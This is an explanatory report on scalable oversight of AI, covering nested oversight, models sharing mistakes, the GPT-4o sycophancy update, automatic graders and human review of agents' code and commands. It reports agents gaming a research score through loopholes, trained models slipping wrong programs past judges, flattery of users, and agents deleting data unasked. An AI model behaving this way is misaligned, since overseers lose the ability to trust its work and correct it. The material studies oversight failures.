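General ability does not translate directly into skill at oversight, so the researchers used several ratings for each model. The rating for general ability came from Chatbot Arena. For each of four games, the researchers calculated one rating for the model as overseer and another for it as the overseer's opponent. In debate, the overseer is the judge, who wins by choosing the right answer. In the party game Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who have to work out which other player is secretly the Mafia. The Mafia eliminates one villager each night.

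As models became more capable, they became better judges of debates but no better at misleading a judge. In the game Mafia, they improved as both mafia and villagers, but more as villagers. These results suggest that progress in AI can help the overseer more than its opponent. However, they apply to models of equal ability, and the overseer is supposed to be weaker than the model it oversees.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, and 10.0% and 9.4% in two other games. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. But in the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

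All four figures are estimates from curves fitted to the results of many games. They assume that models of intermediate ability help the overseer, in a scheme called nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

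Suppose an overseer in some game has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The table shows different ways to cross a 400-point gap.

| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Overseer's lead in the game | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
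| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. A gap of 800 points would take four steps of the same size, and the chance of success would fall to 0.58², or about 33%. If the overseer had no advantage in the game to begin with, adding intermediate models would lower the chance of success, from 9% with a single step across 400 points to 6% with two steps.

Engels and colleagues found the same general decline in their own games, except that in debate the success rate levels off near the 50% a judge could get by guessing. Their exact percentages deserve little weight, because they extrapolated from single steps without ever passing trust from one model to the next, and because they told the models to act deceptively instead of training them to.

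### Mistakes that models share

Multiplying the chances also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If the models in a chain have the same blind spot, a mistake that gets past one overseer is likely to get past the next.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), researchers measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. One existing measure therefore counts only agreement beyond that level:

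$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

They then had nine models judge other models' answers to several thousand difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and every judge still showed a weaker relationship after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the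 questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Similarity also limits what a student can learn from a weak supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The averages also show what "weak" means in these experiments:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
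| Student trained on the supervisor's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The student recovered about 46% of the gap and surpassed its supervisor, which counts against the claim that a supervisor must always be more capable than the learner. But the supervisor was weaker only in size and potential. It had already trained on correct answers to the task, and it was more accurate than the student when the student's training began. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about supervising a learner that is already ahead at the task.

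Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this trend continues, a second AI judge will add less and less to the first. Shi and colleagues' result from October 2026 fits this pattern, because a perfect chooser gained more from adding people to an AI than from adding another AI. All of Goel and colleagues' findings are correlations from questions with fixed answers. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

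### Fatigue, human biases and long training

Using a model as the supervisor leaves out some of the main difficulties of human supervision. A model judges its ten-thousandth answer as carefully as its first, whereas people who trained Cobot lost interest, and hurried raters judged answers by how confident they sounded. These experiments therefore mostly test whether a supervisor is outmatched, and provide little evidence about whether a person could keep up.

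Models have biases too. Kenton and colleagues' judges often favoured an answer because of its position, especially in debates. But human biases may be easier for a learner to pick up. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Such a model could learn to give the answers its supervisors would give, including their mistakes. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no comparable training in predicting smaller models, so the results may be too optimistic.

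Pretraining may also have exposed the students to human answers to similar questions, which would make their abilities easy to draw out. A learner that surpassed people would have to rely on knowledge that no human text contained. Burns and colleagues tested a simple version of this situation with a vision model that had learned from images without labels. The model still became considerably more accurate than the much weaker image classifier that supervised it.

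The largest omission from these experiments is long training of the learner against the judge. Burns and colleagues measured how accurate their reward models were but never trained a learner to score well on them. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment and the players in Engels and colleagues' followed instructions and had no chance to learn from the judge's mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiments, training of this kind made learners better at getting wrong programs past human judges.

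Anthropic's automated researchers were AI agents that spent 800 hours trying to raise a score called performance gap recovered (PGR). Some discovered that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and used it without consulting the supervisor. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answers to the questions they were least sure of. The human researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and tried to close the loopholes, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The agents succeeded even though the score was based on correct answers, and a weak judge's verdicts would have given them many more mistakes to exploit.

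## What happens to human feedback in systems people use

Users of chatbots and coding agents constantly rate answers, approve commands and review code. Developers train later models on some of this feedback. In the best-known case where this went wrong, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

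### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

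An invented example shows how one extra signal can have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer earns more reward when

$$0.5w > 0.3(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.375$$

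Training switches from favouring frankness to favouring flattery as soon as the weight exceeds that value. A developer who raises the weight in small steps may see little change until the preferred answer switches.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in comparisons with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called that decision wrong.

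OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

The user trials were a poor check on this update. They measured whether users liked the answers, which is roughly what the new reward signal measured too, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on both. The expert testers were judging something different, and a few of them noticed that the behaviour was worse. OpenAI gave their judgement less weight than the approval of users who couldn't tell or didn't mind.

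It is less certain that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Still, its explanation fits the earlier finding that the raters most inclined to reward agreement with invalid moral claims were users judging replies to their own messages. People who click a thumb in ChatGPT are also judging replies to their own messages.

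### From human ratings to automatic graders

OpenAI used a more specific signal for its next major model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. This penalised sycophancy, one particular reason users might like an answer, whereas their clicks had shown only that they liked it.

Other developers have also moved much of the scoring away from people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason. For mathematics and programming, a program checked the final answer or ran the code. For general conversation, DeepSeek used a reward model, as in RLHF, but it trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its language models. The last stage of training had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only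 in the final 400 because it found that longer use could lead the learner to exploit them.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, went further in *Kimi K2* (2025). On tasks with no checkable answer, the model compared its own answers against written criteria, some of which people had supplied. To keep the model's judgements accurate, Moonshot also trained it as a judge on tasks where a program could verify the result.

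People still decide what the graders should look for. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model then marks each answer against the criteria, so the test can be run repeatedly without the physicians having to read the answers.

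Direct human ratings are also still in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists human feedback among the training methods, along with a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. These documents show which jobs have moved to automatic graders, but none gives the share of a model's reward that still comes from people.

Automatic grading mainly helps a supervisor who can't keep up, because a program can check a million answers, far more than a physician could. It does less for a supervisor who can't tell good work from bad, because somebody still has to write the criteria and notice when the grader applies them wrongly. People now build the grader instead of marking each answer, or in Ashby's terms, they build a thermostat instead of adjusting the temperature themselves. A mistake in one criterion therefore affects every answer the grader marks.

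### Code review at a company that tripled its output

When a person approves an agent's code or commands, the approval often just lets the code into a product or lets the command run, without training anything. But these approvals show whether people can still respond selectively when agents give them far more than they can read, and any training by human feedback relies on that ability.

The most detailed evidence comes from one software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer merged per month. By April 2026,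 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the increase didn't come merely from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

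The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separate reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals. Combining their percentages with the growth in volume gives approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests before the goal was announced:

| | Before | End of the study |
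|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the additional reviews were silent approvals, and the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each person seems to have been able to comment on only a fairly fixed number of pull requests. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, since good code needs no comment, but then it would be a coincidence that the number of comments stayed level.

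Pull requests merged faster because more of them bypassed the queue for human review, not because reviewing sped up. Among those that received a comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merging. That figure later peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

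### Whether quality suffered

He and colleagues looked for signs that worse code was getting through. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. They also measured how often developers had to fix their own recent work. After merging an AI-written pull request, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week than after merging other work. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were doing more work in general rather than especially more repairs.

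The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. On the table's scale, the number of unmerged pull requests would have risen from 9 to about 47. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers approved everything, although some developers may have abandoned their own pull requests, and the figures do not separate rejections by people from rejections by automatic checks.

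These measures would probably have revealed a sudden collapse in quality, but they are less suited to detecting slower damage. A revert happens only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the change, and people who read less of the code may notice less. Faults in security or design can stay hidden for years. The revert rate also falls if new pull requests increase faster than reverts, and reverts per developer did rise, to about 1.4 times their earlier level. He and colleagues conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and say they cannot rule out other harms.

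The company may also have made a sensible choice. If it had let only trivial changes bypass human review, its reviewers would have become more selective, spending their time on the changes that mattered. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and then monitoring what people no longer read, but they don't show that the company did this. When they compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, people were about equally likely to review both kinds.

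The company's experience also suggests that a measure of success can easily fail to reflect a decline in supervision. The goal was a number of merged pull requests, and that number doubled. Each request counted the same whether a person had studied the change, approved it in a few seconds or never opened it. He and his colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects. A company with older code and less money might see a smaller increase in output and less pressure on its reviewers.

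### Reviews in public repositories

Studies of GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, cover many more projects in less detail. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for fairly popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% had reviews involving people.

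Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read it and approved it silently, so their results may understate how often people review what agents write. By the same standard, the human review rate at the company that He and colleagues studied would fall from 68% to about 21%.

The low figure is also partly due to which projects agents contribute to. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

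However, the content of the comments differed: 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on people's pull requests. Such an instruction is corrective feedback and may be more useful to the agent than a verdict, but it doesn't show that anyone evaluated the result. Duma and colleagues' category for ordinary human review is also broad, since it includes comments that only express thanks or approval.

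Bodkin and colleagues found much higher review rates in projects run by 224 organisations that develop AI. They looked only at merged pull requests and counted formal reviews, which can be submitted without a comment. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, both in early 2024 and in 2026. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so it probably came from a few prolific contributors whose work was reviewed less often.

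The amount of discussion changed far more than the review rate. By June 2026, reviewers of AI-assisted code wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 changed lines as reviewers had in early 2024. For other code, the figure was 46%. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. These figures come from somewhat different groups, but multiplying them gives a rough idea of the total:

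$$2.8 \times 0.46 \approx 1.3$$

Reviewers may therefore have written about as many comments on each contributor's work as before, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The company in He and colleagues' study shows a similar pattern. The drop in comments per line does not prove that reviewers paid less attention, because the code may have needed fewer comments, or AI tools may write longer code for the same job.

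Review was rarest for the most prolific accounts. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but fewer than 30% at the lowest point. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues argue for a new kind of audit, which gives them a reason to stress the decline, but they also report this smaller decline.

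### Approving an agent's actions

Code review happens after an agent has done its work, but some agents also ask for approval along the way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and for a long time it asked the user before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

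If a learner did train on these answers, a user's verdict on a plan would give it about 0.96 bits of information, roughly five times as much as a verdict on a single action (about 0.19 bits).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who judges every command correctly will approve 99.9% of them. Telling this person apart from someone who clicks without reading requires knowing what each does when a dangerous command appears.

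Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who were hired through a research company and told they were in a coding study. At some point in each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users of the product refuse 3% of ordinary requests, which is almost as many, so by then a tester's answer may have been almost no help in telling whether a command was dangerous.

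The testers had less reason to be careful than ordinary users do. They worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs. They may also have assumed that nobody would give them a harmful command. Unless the planted command appeared at a random point, testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness.

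Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those where users approved each action by hand, and 2.4% of those with automatic approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data that a working product relied on. A language model graded the harm, flagged sessions are not typical, and people who prefer to approve each action may do riskier work. Still, these sessions show that manual approval also fails outside artificial tests.

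Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making an automatic check the default instead of manual approval. It reported that this check blocked 89% of the commands it had planted for the testers. Anthropic benefits if manual approval looks ineffective, and it chose both the commands and the test conditions. The result would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the product repeated it with developers working on their own projects.

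### Habit or sound trust

Many users had already stopped answering every permission request. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off.

Users also approve less by hand as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study, summarised on the AI notes website jc-aiwiki, found that people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, up from 5% for users with about ten sessions.

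One interpretation is that users come to trust the agent for good reason. They learn what it does well, stop checking routine steps and intervene when something goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more often during complex tasks and when something looks unusual. That would make them more selective than beginners who approve each step. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, describes the change as gradual and suggests that trust builds steadily.

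The other interpretation is that users get into the habit of saying yes and eventually stop the system from asking. The experiment with planted commands supports this, since testers refused fewer of them later in a session. The breadth of many users' rules also supports it, because a user who had learned exactly which commands were safe could allow only those and keep being asked about the rest.

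Interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention than before. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing the next one and has little need to interrupt it, but a user who switches to automatic approval loses that option. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And people who reach 750 sessions are probably those for whom the agent worked well from the start. The Greek Courier also mentions that some users may simply have been changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product.

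Both interpretations could be right about different decisions. Users reject well over a third of plans, so they are not agreeing to everything out of habit. A plan is short, comes at the start, and can be compared with what the user wanted, whereas a single command is one of dozens or hundreds and its purpose is often hard to tell. The evidence suggests that people judge selectively when an agent asks them a few meaningful questions and stop doing so when it asks many trivial ones. Decisions about plans would therefore be the better source for a developer who wants to learn from users.

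Most of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work are also short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds according to the wiki's summary. But the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. At that length, a supervisor has to work to stay alert for the rare moment when something goes wrong, like the people who watched Atari agents for hours to block catastrophic actions.

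### How developers divide their attention

Interviews give some idea of what explains these numbers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers how they supervised coding agents. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, divided large tasks into small ones and worked out a plan with the agent. One developer had learned not to leave the agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Some wrote the most important piece of code themselves and let the agent complete the rest. This guidance gives the agent more information than a judgment of the finished work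 would, but the developer must already know what a good solution looks like.

The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Some noticed problems from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. When an agent had gone off course, correcting it midway often failed, so they stopped it, rewrote their instructions and started again. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users replace approvals with close monitoring. But these developers mostly assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less need to watch.

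The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Others found that too slow, because agents wrote a lot of code and it was harder to understand than code they had written themselves. Each time they asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so they had to review everything again.

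Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts that developers used instead:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The first shortcut may explain why Claude Code's users are so much stricter about plans than about commands. It is a reasonable use of limited time if the agent does what the plan says. The second is only as good as the tests. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a trained model's wrong programs could pass every test its judges wrote. One interviewed developer recognised this problem and argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then treat the code as a black box. This resembles how language model developers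 write criteria for an automatic grader.

The fourth shortcut concerns the supervisor's competence as well as their time. One developer had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Such a review takes as long as a real one, and the company's records would show a careful human review, but it could catch only mistakes that a newcomer to the language would recognise. Another developer gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more if they agreed. This helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

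Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They interviewed only 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The interviews show what some experienced users did, but not how common each practice is. They took place in July and August 2025, before much of the growth in agents' output at the company that He and colleagues studied.

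Relying on an agent may also make people worse at judging it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning to use a new programming library. Those who had AI help understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and saved no significant time on average. If this also happens over years of work, the gap between supervisor and learner will widen as agents improve and the people who review their work get less practice.

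### Reviewing the work that trains the next model

Human approval of code matters most for training when the code is itself used to train models. AI companies now use agents to write much of the software they build new models with, which can include the automatic graders that have replaced human raters. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

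A person who approves a faulty grader without reading it in effect approves every score it gives. The grader might, for example, reward programs that cheat to pass their tests, and a learner would have millions of attempts to find that fault. Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws may be impossible to detect once they have influenced a model, and that removing them can require retraining it.

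Under one proposal, auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain, without AI help, how it works and why they built it that way. Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If the people responsible for a quarter of projects did not understand their work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. No company has yet tried the scheme. Its main advantage over counting reviews is that it would distinguish people who understood a change from those who only clicked to approve it.
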